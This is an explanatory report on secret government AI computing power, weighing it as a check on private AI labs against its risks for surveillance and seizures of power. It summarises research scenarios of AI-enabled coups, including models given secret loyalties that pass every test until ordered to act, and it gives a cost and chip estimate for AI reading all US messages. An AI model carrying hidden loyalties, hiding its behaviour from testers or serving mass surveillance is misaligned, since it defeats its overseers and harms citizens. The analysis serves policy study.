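# Secret government AI computing power: a check on private labs or a danger to democracy

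## What secret state computing power is, and what is disputed

Secret state compute is computing power for artificial intelligence that a government reserves for its own use on classified networks. "Compute" is the industry's term for the chips, data centres and electricity that AI models need. In the United States, the main users are the Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War), the intelligence agencies and the nuclear weapons laboratories. They want much more of it, and the Pentagon alone requested $29.5 billion for AI supercomputers and secure data centres in fiscal 2027, according to the trade publication DefenseScoop. People disagree about what this growth means for democracy. Some think it would let elected governments avoid depending on a handful of AI companies, while others worry that a government could use it against its own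 citizens, out of sight of Congress, the courts and the press.

Other governments are also buying computing power, much of it openly. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, tracks "sovereign AI" projects, which are state-backed efforts to secure a country's own AI capacity. According to its paper *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, 59 percent of these projects are data centres, supercomputers or other infrastructure, and governments announced more infrastructure projects in the first three months of 2026 than in all of 2024.

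### Why AI depends on compute

A model like the ones behind ChatGPT is a very large file of numbers called weights. To train a model, computers pass enormous amounts of text through it and adjust the weights a little at a time to improve its output. Running the finished model, or "inference", means loading the weights onto chips and calculating an answer to each request.

*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) describes training as a large, infrequent task that takes millions of chip-hours over weeks or months, once for each generation of model. Inference uses computing power every time a model runs, which happens billions of times over its life. Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, has 2,560 AI superchips. Running around the clock, they provide about 1.8 million chip-hours a month, so a training run of five million chip-hours would occupy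 the entire machine for almost three months. Once a finished model is loaded on Venado, scientists from three nuclear laboratories can share it.

Inference still takes a lot of computation, partly because many recent models work through a problem in steps before they answer. The type of chip also matters, because a spy agency with old chips may be unable to run the newest models. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (2026), a reprint from the New York Times, reported that the CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA) could not test or use the newest versions of ChatGPT on their classified cloud in May 2026. Those versions needed Nvidia's Grace Blackwell superchip, which requires a lot of electricity and specialised liquid cooling, and the agencies had not set aside enough money in earlier years for suitable buildings.

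This is why governments treat chips and data centres as instruments of power. The UK government's *UK Compute Roadmap*, published in July 2025, says that countries able to build and direct world-class compute will shape AI, while the rest consume it. But a government with enough compute to run a model may still be unable to make one, and would then depend on whoever trains the models it runs.

### Classified networks

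American classification rules come from a presidential order, Executive Order 13526. The text on GovInfo, the government's publishing service, sets three levels based on the harm that disclosure could reasonably be expected to do to national security. Top Secret is for "exceptionally grave damage", Secret is for serious damage, and Confidential is for lesser damage. The order still governed classification in August 2026, according to *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* by ISOO, the National Archives office that oversees classification.

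The classification levels apply to information, so a computer comes under them when people put classified information on it. The building, network and staff must then meet the same standard. The most closely held intelligence must be handled in a Sensitive Compartmented Information Facility (SCIF), a sealed site officially accredited for such material. Private companies can work in SCIFs. *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the cloud company CoreWeave announced that it would place its AI platform in SCIF-accredited data centres, with the defence contractor Leidos handling accreditation and secure design. Constantin sees clearance, rather than chips, as the constraint. This seems slightly at odds with the shortage two months earlier, but both accounts could be right if modern chips in cleared buildings are scarce.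 Companies cannot quickly convert an ordinary data centre to classified work.

Classified networks are also deliberately kept off the public internet, so models have to be physically carried to them. Joshua Keating, who visited Los Alamos in January 2026 for Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, reported that OpenAI representatives had arrived there under armed guard in May 2025, carrying the weights of the company's o3 model in locked metal briefcases. Agencies could avoid some of this trouble by working on unclassified networks, but former intelligence officials told the New York Times that doing so could expose secrets.

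Some government computing systems are more secret than others. Los Alamos has published the number and type of Venado's chips and let Keating see the machine, but officials would not let him put questions to the model. The public knows that Venado exists and roughly what it is for, but very little about what anyone asks it to do. Even the spy agencies' $9 billion budget request for chips was secret until current and former officials described it to reporters.

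### Ownership, operation, weights and rules

The phrase "government compute" conflates four things: owning the building and chips, operating them, owning the model's weights, and setting the rules of use. A state can do one of these without doing the others. Venado is a simple example.

Thom Mason, the director of Los Alamos National Laboratory, calls the machine "a government computing resource" in the laboratory's announcement that o3 was running on it (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025). The state owns the hardware but does not operate it directly. A private company, Triad National Security, manages the laboratory for the nuclear security arm of the Department of Energy. OpenAI made the model and has some say over how the laboratories use it. For nuclear security work, OpenAI's *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025) promised "careful and selective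 review of use cases" and safety consultations by company researchers who hold security clearances.

Having a copy of a model's weights is different from having rights in them. Venado holds a copy of o3, but the licence determines whether the government may alter that copy, retrain it or hand it to another agency. Neither announcement mentions a transfer of rights. Such rights matter to the armed forces, which want systems they can modify and upgrade. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* calls the Pentagon's strategy for acquiring such intellectual property "conflicted".

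A government can also pay to develop a system without owning it. *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) gives the example of the Maven Smart System, a command platform that the US military uses to choose targets. Taxpayers funded its development, but the software company Palantir owns it and licenses it to the military.

Still, who holds a copy of the model affects who can enforce the rules on its use. OpenAI's February 2026 agreement with the Pentagon differs from the arrangement at Los Alamos. According to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the company supplies its models only through the cloud and runs its own safety software around them, including classifiers, which are programs that flag forbidden uses. It can therefore watch for violations itself, and it says it could end the contract if it found any. A company that has delivered its weights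 to a machine with no outside connection presumably has less power to do this, and has to rely more on its cleared staff and the government's good faith. Grogan extends this reasoning and argues that the state is most independent when it runs open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, because no supplier can withdraw them.

The rules come largely from contracts. OpenAI's deal allows "all lawful purposes" but adds restrictions, including a bar on intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. A pure any-lawful-use clause would let the government do whatever the law permits, with no further limits from the company. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) calls the general approach "regulation by contract" and finds it "profoundly inadequate". The approach is also fragile. A dispute over such terms led the Pentagon to break with Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models,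 and by September 2026 the Pentagon was about to finish moving its classified AI work elsewhere (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

Government-owned compute means chips and facilities that belong to the state, as opposed to capacity that it rents. Secret state compute means any compute that a government reserves for itself on classified networks, whoever owns the hardware.

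### Public compute and secret compute

A state-held computer can be used for open or secret work, and Venado has done both. In its first year it did open science, including work on materials, disease and the electricity grid. During 2025 Los Alamos moved it to a classified network for national security research, such as the study of how plutonium ages. The machine and its manager stayed the same, but the move cut off several research projects that had been using it. Keating found that this loss was one major reason the laboratory planned two successors, one for weapons research and the other for less sensitive science.

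Many governments openly fund computing power. The British roadmap includes more computing capacity for public research. In the United States, an article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, sets out the case for public support: universities cannot afford enough chips for state-of-the-art clusters, and research that benefits everyone is hard to finance from sales. Outsiders can apply to use these machines, publish their results and complain about how the state allocates access.

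Secret compute that the government does not own is just as common. American intelligence agencies, for example, run their classified models mainly on Amazon's cloud networks. Public ownership and secrecy therefore need separate justifications, and objections to secrecy do not apply to a public research machine.

### The two positions

Supporters of state-held compute worry about private power. A few companies build the frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time), and a government that rents them has to accept much of what the seller decides. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, has said that the military's rules cannot be "in the hands of one private company". Toh and Mullins, who are much more critical of the military's use of AI, also want it to depend less on companies. They argue that a military that rents its AI has limited ability to control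 or oversee it, and that democratic control requires the government to rebuild its own capacity. Supporters also have an international argument. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, argues that AI infrastructure will shape the global balance of power and that democracies have only a short time to pull ahead.

People who fear secret state computing power worry that the government itself might misuse it. Powerful AI on classified networks could make it practical to watch a whole population. It could also help a head of government or close allies seize power by using the state to escape elections, courts or the legislature. Secrecy is central to the fear because the people who might object would not know what was happening. Grogan regards government control of strategic AI as more or less inevitable, but still warns of a classified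 track whose capabilities the public "cannot see, measure, or govern". A milder form of the worry arose in November 2026, when experts urged the Pentagon to share more about its renamed AI office, as the office's predecessor had done, according to Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*.

Toh and Mullins want the state to own more and to be accountable for how it uses force, and their argument does not require the public to know less, so the positions are not exact opposites. Much of the disagreement is about whether anyone outside the executive branch can see enough of a classified system to stop its misuse.

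### What the evidence can establish

Direct evidence about classified systems is scarce, and each kind of indirect evidence has limits. Budget documents show what an administration wants to buy and on what scale, but the money must still be appropriated and the data centres built. Even a large sum for "infrastructure" does not show who will operate the machines or hold rights in the models.

Contracts are better sources on those points, when outsiders can get them. The Intercept, a news site, had to sue for the Pentagon's agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million, and received more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted (Biddle, 2026, *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*). Only one of the contracts covered work on a classified network. Even a complete contract shows only what the parties promised, which may differ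 from what they do. Company statements, such as OpenAI's account of its own deal, are useful for the wording they quote, but the companies have an interest in how their deals look. Anonymous officials can disclose what no document does, as with the $9 billion request, but readers have little way to check their claims.

History can show how officials behaved once they had a secret capability and how long it took others to find out, but the sample is skewed because historians can only study programmes that were revealed. An ongoing dispute between a government and a company shows what each side will do under pressure. That is better evidence than their stated principles, but it is a single case with its own personalities and politics.

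Assessing an oversight body requires looking at both its legal powers and how often it has used them. A committee or court that meets in secret and reports no abuse may have found none, or may have been unable to look. Experiments on AI models are the cleanest evidence in one respect, because researchers control the conditions and can repeat the test. But they show only what a particular model did with particular instructions, and a government could retrain its own copy to behave differently. Practice abroad can prove that a form of oversight works in another country, but whether it would work in the United States depends on how much it relies on that country's constitution and habits.

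## The case that state-held computing power checks private AI labs

Supporters of state-held compute point out that a few unelected company executives decide what the most capable AI systems will do, who may use them and on what terms. A government that rents those systems cannot inspect them closely or replace them quickly, and it may have to accept conditions it dislikes. If it had its own chips and engineers, it could test what the companies sell, build some systems itself and refuse a bad deal. Supporters also argue that if somebody has to hold this much power, it should be people whom voters can remove.

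There is good evidence that governments depend on the labs, and few people in the debate would prefer to let lab executives make the decisions. It is much less certain that having its own chips and staff would give a government a real alternative, because the government could still need the labs' models.

Sitaraman and Pascal (2024), in *The National Security Case for Public AI*, set out the argument most fully. Their main example of dependence is Starlink, the satellite network controlled by Elon Musk, who has acknowledged withholding its service to thwart a Ukrainian attack. They ask whether one person or company should be able to undermine American policy in a major war. They also describe a more ordinary problem, "lock-in", in which a sole supplier can raise prices or demand concessions from the government. And they warn that a contractor might withhold a critical product over a political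 disagreement. In early 2026, Pentagon officials thought a contractor might be about to do this to them.

### Different versions of the argument

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, traces the alarm to the American raid on Venezuela in January 2026. The military got Anthropic's Claude partly through Palantir, and Anthropic asked Palantir whether the operation had used Claude. Anthropic described the question as routine, but Fortune (2026) reports that Michael took it as a warning and wondered what would happen to American forces if a guardrail or a refusal stopped the software during the next such operation.

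Michael argued that Congress passes laws, the president signs them and agencies write the detailed regulations, so a company that forbids what the law allows is making military policy. He called this "not democratic" in remarks quoted in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO says it's 'not democratic' for Anthropic to limit military use* (2026). He also thought such limits were impractical. According to Pirate Wires, when Anthropic raised the possibility of exceptions to its terms, Michael replied that he could not know every exception for a department of three million people. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered that the law had not caught up with some of the dangers of AI. He also told CBS News that in a free market different companies can offer different products.

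Michael has a stronger case on surveillance, where he could cite laws that Congress had passed, than on autonomous weapons, where he cited regulations that the Pentagon had written for itself and could rewrite. A company that refuses to supply such weapons is therefore overriding the executive branch more than Congress. Michael called the leading AI companies "national champions" and wanted them all to keep selling to the Pentagon, with guardrails suited to military work. He did not ask for state ownership, but an opinion article on Fox News said the government must own its core military algorithms outright.

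Toh and Mullins see the quarrel as the latest result of decades of government outsourcing. During the Second World War, government planners dictated terms to industry, including prices and wages. From the end of the 1970s, the government outsourced more and more, and lost much of its ability to produce weapons, maintain systems and manage purchases. After the Cold War, the defence industry merged into a few dominant firms, and the promised savings never came. In *The Business of Military AI*, a report for the Brennan Center for Justice, Toh and Ayoub (2026) add that technology executives are taking a larger part in making policy, including policy on how the Pentagon buys technology.

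Toh and Mullins are mainly concerned with data. Palantir's Maven platform holds vast amounts of information from military sensors, data brokers and the open web, and its models use this to make targeting recommendations. Even with plenty of chips, the Pentagon would still depend on Palantir if it could reach that data only through the company's software. Toh and Mullins therefore call for rebuilding centred on such data systems, with the government still buying commercial technology where that works. They accept that the rebuilding would be inefficient and expensive at first.

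Supporters of a "public option" also have civilian uses in mind. Sitaraman and Pascal want the government to own and run data centres, organise public data, train models and hire the staff for this work, alongside private industry. They argue that suppliers would face more competition even if only government agencies used the result, because agencies could take work in-house. They found existing American programmes too small and too reliant on companies. The National AI Research Resource, a research scheme, depended on the dominant AI firms for computing power, for example. They also want rules like those for railways and utilities, such as keeping cloud companies from developing models.

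*If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, August 2026) proposes turning both companies into public agencies if they fail financially. Congress would oversee model development, as it does with national laboratories, and local or regional utilities would run the data centres. Both companies had filed in June to sell shares to the public, amid talk of trillion-dollar valuations, but Schneier and Sanders doubt that either can last as a private firm.

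Owning shares in AI labs differs from owning computing capacity because a state that profits from the labs would have less reason to restrain them. Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to take a 50 percent stake in companies such as OpenAI, and Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supported the principle but not the percentage. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) suggests that companies might agree to give up stock because they expect the government to protect its investment with favourable policies.

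Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, goes furthest towards secret state compute. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would have some form of project to build superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans. He thought it could be a joint venture between labs, cloud companies and the government instead of literal nationalisation, with a few hundred core researchers working at a secure site. He doubted that private companies could protect their models from Chinese spies, and expected competition to push at least some of them to neglect safety.

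His democratic argument is that societies decided long ago to have elected governments control the military. Superintelligence would at first be the most powerful weapon, so in his view leaving it with a chief executive would be the radical choice. Leicht argues in *Three Notes on 'Situational Awareness'* that companies have little reason to build something if they expect the government to take it. Even papers sympathetic to a national project admit that it would be dangerous. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) concedes that superintelligence would concentrate power "in unprecedented ways", and *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes seven safety features to reduce the risks of direct government control.

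### If a company's leaders tried to seize power

Aschenbrenner also thinks the head of a lab with superintelligence could plausibly overthrow the US government. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, describes how this might happen. In one scenario, a company automates its own AI research and then most other work, replaces its employees, and builds factories and robots on a huge scale. When the government tries to break up the monopoly, the chief executive orders the robots to make an army of tiny drones, which disable the country's military and political leaders.

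A slower route relies on what Forethought calls secret loyalties. A company's chief executive tells its AI systems to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to that one person. Those models pass the loyalty on to their successors, and eventually the armed forces buy some of them. The models behave well in every test until they receive the order to act.

No lab is known to have tried anything like this, and Forethought stresses that it would take AI far beyond what existed in 2025. But the scenarios show that to resist, a government would need to be able to notice a sudden jump in one company's abilities, defend its own networks against very skilled hacking, and examine models before giving them control of anything dangerous. Forethought recommends building technical expertise in both the executive and the legislature, and developing military systems with AI from several independent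 projects.

Compute would help with testing and defence, but not much if the government used it to run models from the same company that was plotting. A model with a secret loyalty would keep it on a government machine, and auditors would need access to the model's training data and internal workings to have a good chance of detecting it. Forethought also advises against merging AI development into a single government project unless other risks make it necessary, because officials could seize power with the same tools.

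### The classified review of frontier models

The closest thing in practice to this kind of state check is *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. It gave agencies 60 days to design a review of powerful new models. They had to set up a classified process for measuring how good a model is at cyber operations. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. The order states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence or permit.

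Breaking Defense (2026) points out that developers cannot opt out of the NSA's benchmarking. Still, the order gives the government no power to make a company hand over an unreleased model. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the review could miss important risks if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow or the time is too short.

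Because the criteria are secret, developers may not know in advance whether their models meet the threshold, and the public will not get the usual chance to comment on the standard, according to *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* also raises the question of who will be able to learn the results of the evaluations.

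Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a Democratic-leaning think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) that the review is voluntary only in name. He relies mainly on what happened next. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls, which restrict foreigners' access to a technology, to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the public lost access to them. Two weeks later OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. In July Axios reported that the administration had given the company "the green light" for a broad launch. The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it.

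Conner worries about favouritism. An administration could secretly give the Republican National Committee early access to a new model as a "trusted partner" before an election and refuse it to the Democratic National Committee, or hold back one company's model while approving a competitor's. He wants Congress to require disclosure and access to the courts, and perhaps to give itself the power to overrule such decisions. He acknowledges that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same.

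Outsiders cannot be sure that OpenAI agreed because it feared the same treatment as Anthropic. The company said only that the government had asked. But the sequence of events makes "voluntary" a doubtful description. It also weakens the case for state compute, because the administration forced one leading lab to withdraw its best models and got another to delay a launch without needing its own data centre. The American state already has strong legal powers to stop a lab. Having its own compute might also let it carry on without that lab and judge models independently.

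### What a working check would need

To check private labs, the government would need computing power that a supplier could not switch off, knowledge of what the labs have, and models under its own control. Someone outside the agency running the machines would also need the power to hold it accountable. Secrecy helps with some of these requirements, but much less than its advocates might hope.

Independent capacity is expensive. An August commentary from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2026) argues that national security demand for AI far exceeds even optimistic scenarios for government supply, and that the Pentagon should rely more on commercial infrastructure. This rules out complete self-sufficiency, but a check on private labs may not require it. If a supplier withdrew, the government would mainly need enough capacity to keep its most important systems running. Software is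 an easier place to start. An article in War on the Rocks argues that the Pentagon could build and own nearly all its applications if it bought infrastructure, AI coding tools and access to models for its existing developers.

Staff may be harder to get than chips. A June 2026 presidential memorandum created plans for a reserve of outside AI experts, and Americans for Responsible Innovation's *America's Military Is Racing to Integrate AI* reads this as an admission that the government cannot permanently hire all the people it would need in a crisis. In *A critique of the call for public AI*, Lockwood (2024), who works in the AI infrastructure business, complains that government-minded proposals often rest on ideas six months out of date, a very long time in the industry. Secrecy makes hiring harder still, since security clearances shrink the pool of recruits. The government needs classified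 machines as a fallback for classified work, but for everything else an open public data centre would give it as much bargaining power as a secret one.

Buying chips does not reveal to a government what the labs have built. Forethought noted in 2025 that developers had no duty to disclose publicly what their internal models could do, and the leaders of a lab might hide a model's abilities even from their own staff. Disclosure rules and inspections would address this problem more directly. Some confidentiality is useful, because companies will not readily share unreleased models without it, and detailed results of hacking tests could help criminals. But the Congressional Research Service describes earlier agreements that allowed the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a civilian agency, to examine new models from OpenAI and Anthropic before release. Those agreements did not provide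 for public transparency either, but they suggest that early access does not require an intelligence agency. The government could keep test results confidential while publishing the rules and the names of the models it reviewed.

It is easier for a government to get models it controls, as long as it does not need the very best. Schneier and Sanders say that open-source and Chinese models are only a few months behind the leading labs, and that Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already operate public AI labs. An agency could copy an openly published model onto a classified machine and adapt it with secret data. A few months' delay matters little for most government work, but it could matter enormously in Forethought's scenarios, where self-improving AI turns a short lead into a very large one.

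Secrecy does the most damage to accountability. Sitaraman and Pascal expect public AI to receive more oversight from Congress, the courts and the media than private AI does. That is reasonable for an open public data centre but doubtful for a classified one, whose work reporters cannot see and most members of Congress may know little about. The claim that an elected government holds this power more legitimately than a private lab depends on voters being able to remove those who misuse it, which they cannot do if they never hear of the misuse. Even without secrecy, public ownership may not produce an independent check. Vanderbilt Law School's *VPA Releases New Paper on the Global Rise of Public Artificial Intelligence* distinguishes true public options from "state-corporate fusion", and a government fused with its AI companies would be poorly placed to restrain them.

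### The danger of a government monopoly

Dean Ball, the main drafter of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, fears that a government check on private labs could do more harm than the problem it is meant to solve. He discussed the NSA's review on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution in mid-2026, shortly before joining OpenAI. In the transcript, *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, he warns that "government monopolization of frontier AI is potentially how we get very scary outcomes" for civil liberties. He said he would make the same criticism whoever was president. OpenAI would benefit from fewer restrictions on releasing models, but his argument does not depend on that.

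He also thinks secrecy leads to bad decisions. A society works out how to handle a new technology by having many people think about it at once, and public debate lets lawmakers use what those people learn. Under the new arrangements, he said, about 20 people were improvising the rules, and 15 of them did not know much about AI. He wanted Congress to be involved, and the public to know about the most advanced models and, as far as possible, to use them.

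The best reply is Aschenbrenner's comparison with nuclear weapons. He writes that the US military could already seize power, and that Americans guard against this with laws, courts, elections and generals' willingness to refuse illegal orders, not by giving private companies their own nuclear arsenals. These institutions have lasted for centuries, while he writes that the special governance arrangements of AI labs "collapsed the first time they were tested".

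This is a good argument against trusting the labs, but it does not fully answer Ball. A president might use AI to read citizens' messages or to replace officials who refuse an order, neither of which is possible with a nuclear missile. The institutions that Aschenbrenner trusts also cannot restrain a project they do not know about. He notes in a footnote to *Situational Awareness* that Congress and even the vice-president did not know about the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. He suggests requiring Senate confirmation for the key officials of an AI project.

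A public option avoids much of the problem because it would leave the private labs in place. Schneier on Security's *Public AI as an Alternative to Corporate AI* describes it as a counterbalance to the companies, not a replacement for them. But it would also weaken a restraint on the government. Ball concedes that the government could in principle commandeer the labs' computing power under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets it direct private industry. He expects it to hold back, partly because the state and the labs need each other. The more capable the government's own AI becomes, the less it will need the labs and the less reason it will have to hold back.

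## The case that secret state AI could enable surveillance or a seizure of power

A government also depends on soldiers and civil servants to carry out its orders and policies, and any of them can refuse, stall or talk to a reporter. Critics of secret state AI fear that sufficiently capable systems could replace these people, and that few outsiders would see it happening on classified networks.

The most detailed version of this argument is in *AI-Enabled Coups*, the Forethought report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar that the company takeover scenarios come from. The three writers think heads of state and military officials could attempt a coup too. Their argument concerns AI that outperforms the best human experts at weapons design, strategic planning, hacking and similar work.

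### Why rulers need people who can refuse

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that dictators have needed a coalition of supporters to administer the state and prevent uprisings. If AI that obeyed the dictator could do this work, those supporters would lose their leverage over the dictator.

Leaders' dependence on other people to carry out their orders also protects democracies. When South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024, several military commanders refused orders, which probably prevented something worse, according to Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*. Bureaucracy also slows leaders down, because they have to work through thousands of officials, some of whom will delay carrying out an order that looks unlawful.

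In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson distinguishes military coups from what he calls executive coups. In an executive coup, a sitting leader removes the checks on their office one by one, for example by filling the courts and the legislature with loyalists. His main example is Venezuela, which went from a fairly healthy democracy to an authoritarian state. Military coups almost never happen in mature democracies, but he thinks executive coups are a real possibility there even without AI.

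Leaders who try to seize power today have to keep many people on their side. They need an ideology that supporters can believe in, and they cannot be too blatant. Davidson also mentions a military regime in Ghana that handed back power because discontent was so widespread. A regime with enough capable AI might not need the discontented people to cooperate.

### Which dangers secret compute makes worse

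Forethought identifies three risk factors: AI staff loyal to one leader, AI with hidden loyalties, and a few people having exclusive access to the strongest AI capabilities. Secret state compute affects each differently.

A leader could demand loyal AI staff openly. A president might argue that military AI must obey the commander-in-chief, as soldiers do, and replace officials with systems that put presidential instructions first and do little to check whether they are legal. Davidson thinks current American law might allow this for military robots, because the Constitution's framers did not have robots in mind, although it would violate the Constitution's evident purpose. Existing military AI would not prevent this, because its designers built it to follow instructions and left legal judgement to human operators.

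This danger exists even without secret compute, since a leader could install obedient AI in an unclassified office. But Davidson and his colleagues expect public scrutiny to create pressure for AI that follows the law, and classification removes much of that scrutiny. An agency that holds a model's weights on its own machines could also retrain the model to be more obedient without the supplier knowing. Even a supplier that runs the model itself may see little of how the agency uses it, because government contracts often forbid the supplier to keep any data, as Forethought notes.

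Davidson thinks hidden loyalties, such as those a chief executive might plant in a lab's models, are mainly a danger from companies, because a president can claim a legitimate reason to demand loyalty openly and so has no need to risk discovery. Government-owned compute could reduce the danger if officials used it to examine models from several labs, but could increase it if the state merged AI development into a single classified project. There might then be nobody outside the project with the skill to audit its models, and every agency would depend on models from the same source.

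Secret compute contributes most directly to exclusive access. AI's strongest hacking and weapons-design abilities will probably never be sold to the public, and heads of state could demand access to them on national security grounds. Davidson estimated a 40 percent chance that better software alone would bring three years of progress, at recent rates, in the first four months after AI fully takes over AI research. Three years is roughly the gap between GPT-2, which could barely stay on topic, and ChatGPT. If progress were that fast, a small group with a new model four months before everyone else would have an enormous advantage. It could use the model to plan political campaigns, find loopholes in constitutional safeguards, or break into military systems.

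The 30 days of voluntary early access under the June 2026 executive order fall far short of this, partly because the lab's own staff also have the model during that time.

Davidson also doubts that exclusive access would be enough for an executive coup, unless the AI were so advanced that it could quickly design and build a private arsenal. He thinks a leader would more likely use it for advice on putting loyal AI into the army and the civil service. Loyal AI throughout the military could be enough even without secret advice from a highly capable AI, he thinks, because the strategy is obvious. Secret compute would therefore mainly help a leader gain exclusive access, which Davidson considers the less decisive advantage. Replacing soldiers and officials with loyal AI is more dangerous, and would be difficult to hide in a data centre.

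### Deeks's "double black box"

Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, describes a problem that can arise even when everyone in government means well. In Just Security's *The Double Black Box*, she calls national security decision-making a black box because classification hides it from most of the people who might object. Many AI systems are also black boxes because users and even programmers generally cannot tell why a system made a particular recommendation. When an agency uses such a system in secret, even the officials who know about a decision may be unable to explain it.

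Deeks describes the consequences in Miller Center's *Losing public law values*, an excerpt from her 2025 book. Few secret operations reach a court, so government lawyers do much of the work of keeping them legal. These lawyers can ask a human official for reasons, but they have a harder time learning which factors an algorithm weighed. Finding out whether a contractor trained it on data that the government should have had a warrant to collect is harder still. Some laws also assume that a person will make a certain judgement, which leaves lawyers unsure whether the agency may use AI. Engineers gain influence because they decide what the system should prioritise, though they may have no legal training.

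Judges and legislators depend on what agencies tell them, and agencies can get it wrong. Deeks recalls that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence misunderstood how some NSA surveillance tools worked, even though they did not use AI, and so misinformed the FISA court, which reviews foreign-intelligence surveillance in closed session. Members of Congress have long struggled to understand technically complex programmes, including ones they had permission to see. Senior officials may not do much better. The staff of the National Security Commission on AI, an expert group that Congress created, interviewed many who freely admitted that they did not understand basic AI concepts.

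She calls the result "double unaccountability". After an American drone strike kills civilians, secrecy can prevent outsiders from learning whether the military or the CIA carried it out. If AI helped choose the target, investigators must also work out whether to blame the developer, the supplier of the training data or the officer who trusted its recommendation. Freedom of information law does not apply to the contractors.

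AI has one advantage over human officials, whose private thoughts leave no record. As Forethought points out, AI agents write out much of their reasoning and automatically leave records, which other AI systems can search for signs of misconduct. But someone outside the chain of command must be able to read those records, and the agency largely controls access to them on a classified network. Deeks counts technology companies among the outsiders who could restrain the agencies, but they would have less leverage over a government that owned and operated its own AI.

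### Surveillance without a coup

Mass surveillance doesn't require a coup or superhuman AI. Governments have long been able to intercept more communications than their staff could read, and a cheap language model can read the rest.

A rough calculation shows how cheaply a government could use AI to read every private message that people in the United States send. AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. The example uses the 2025 list price of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a low-cost model, which is $0.10 per million tokens read and $0.40 per million tokens written. The model reads each person's messages together once a day and writes a short assessment. The message volumes are assumptions.

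| Item | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | 340 million people, 50 messages each per day, 40 tokens per message | 680 billion tokens a day |
| Instructions to the model | 500 tokens per person per day | 170 billion tokens a day |
| Assessments | 20 tokens per person per day | 6.8 billion tokens a day |
| Cost of reading | $0.10 per million tokens | $85,000 a day |
| Cost of writing | $0.40 per million tokens | $2,720 a day |
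| Total | 365 days | about $32 million a year |

That comes to about nine cents per person per year. If people sent ten times as much text, the bill would be about $255 million. If the volume stayed the same but the model were 50 times as expensive, the bill would be $1.6 billion, less than a fifth of the $9 billion that American spy agencies sought for chips in 2026.

Human readers could not do this at any plausible cost. A person reading 250 words a minute for eight hours gets through 120,000 words a day, so more than four million readers would be needed every day. In 1989, East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time staff and some 180,000 informants for a population of roughly 16 million. The same proportions in the United States would mean about 1.9 million full-time staff and 3.7 million informants.

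The comparison overstates AI's advantage, because Stasi officers also followed people, searched homes and conducted interrogations. The $32 million does not cover intercepting or storing the messages, and many messaging services use encryption that would stop a government from reading them in transit. Mistakes would also be expensive, because a model that wrongly flagged one person in a thousand each day would produce 340,000 false alarms. Somebody would have to investigate them or let another AI system judge them.

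Still, neither money nor chips would be much of an obstacle. A model with 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in its weights) needs about 20 billion arithmetic operations to process a token. If each chip sustained 400 trillion operations a second, about 500 chips could keep up with the whole country's messages, and Venado has 2,560. Because a government could carry out this kind of surveillance without vast secret data centres, limiting their size would do little to prevent it. Limits on which messages and records the government may collect would matter much more, though earlier programmes give reason to doubt that agencies always respect such limits.

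*From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) finds that fragmented AI systems, like centralised ones, can advance authoritarianism, and that they escape oversight precisely because they are so spread out. The study examines six systems used for surveillance, policing and military targeting in the United States, Britain, the Netherlands, Israel, China and Russia. They include Flock Safety's licence-plate cameras in the United States and British police vans with live facial recognition. The study relies on public documents, so its evidence on covert systems is incomplete. Classified compute could make these systems more dangerous by enabling one agency to combine them in secret.

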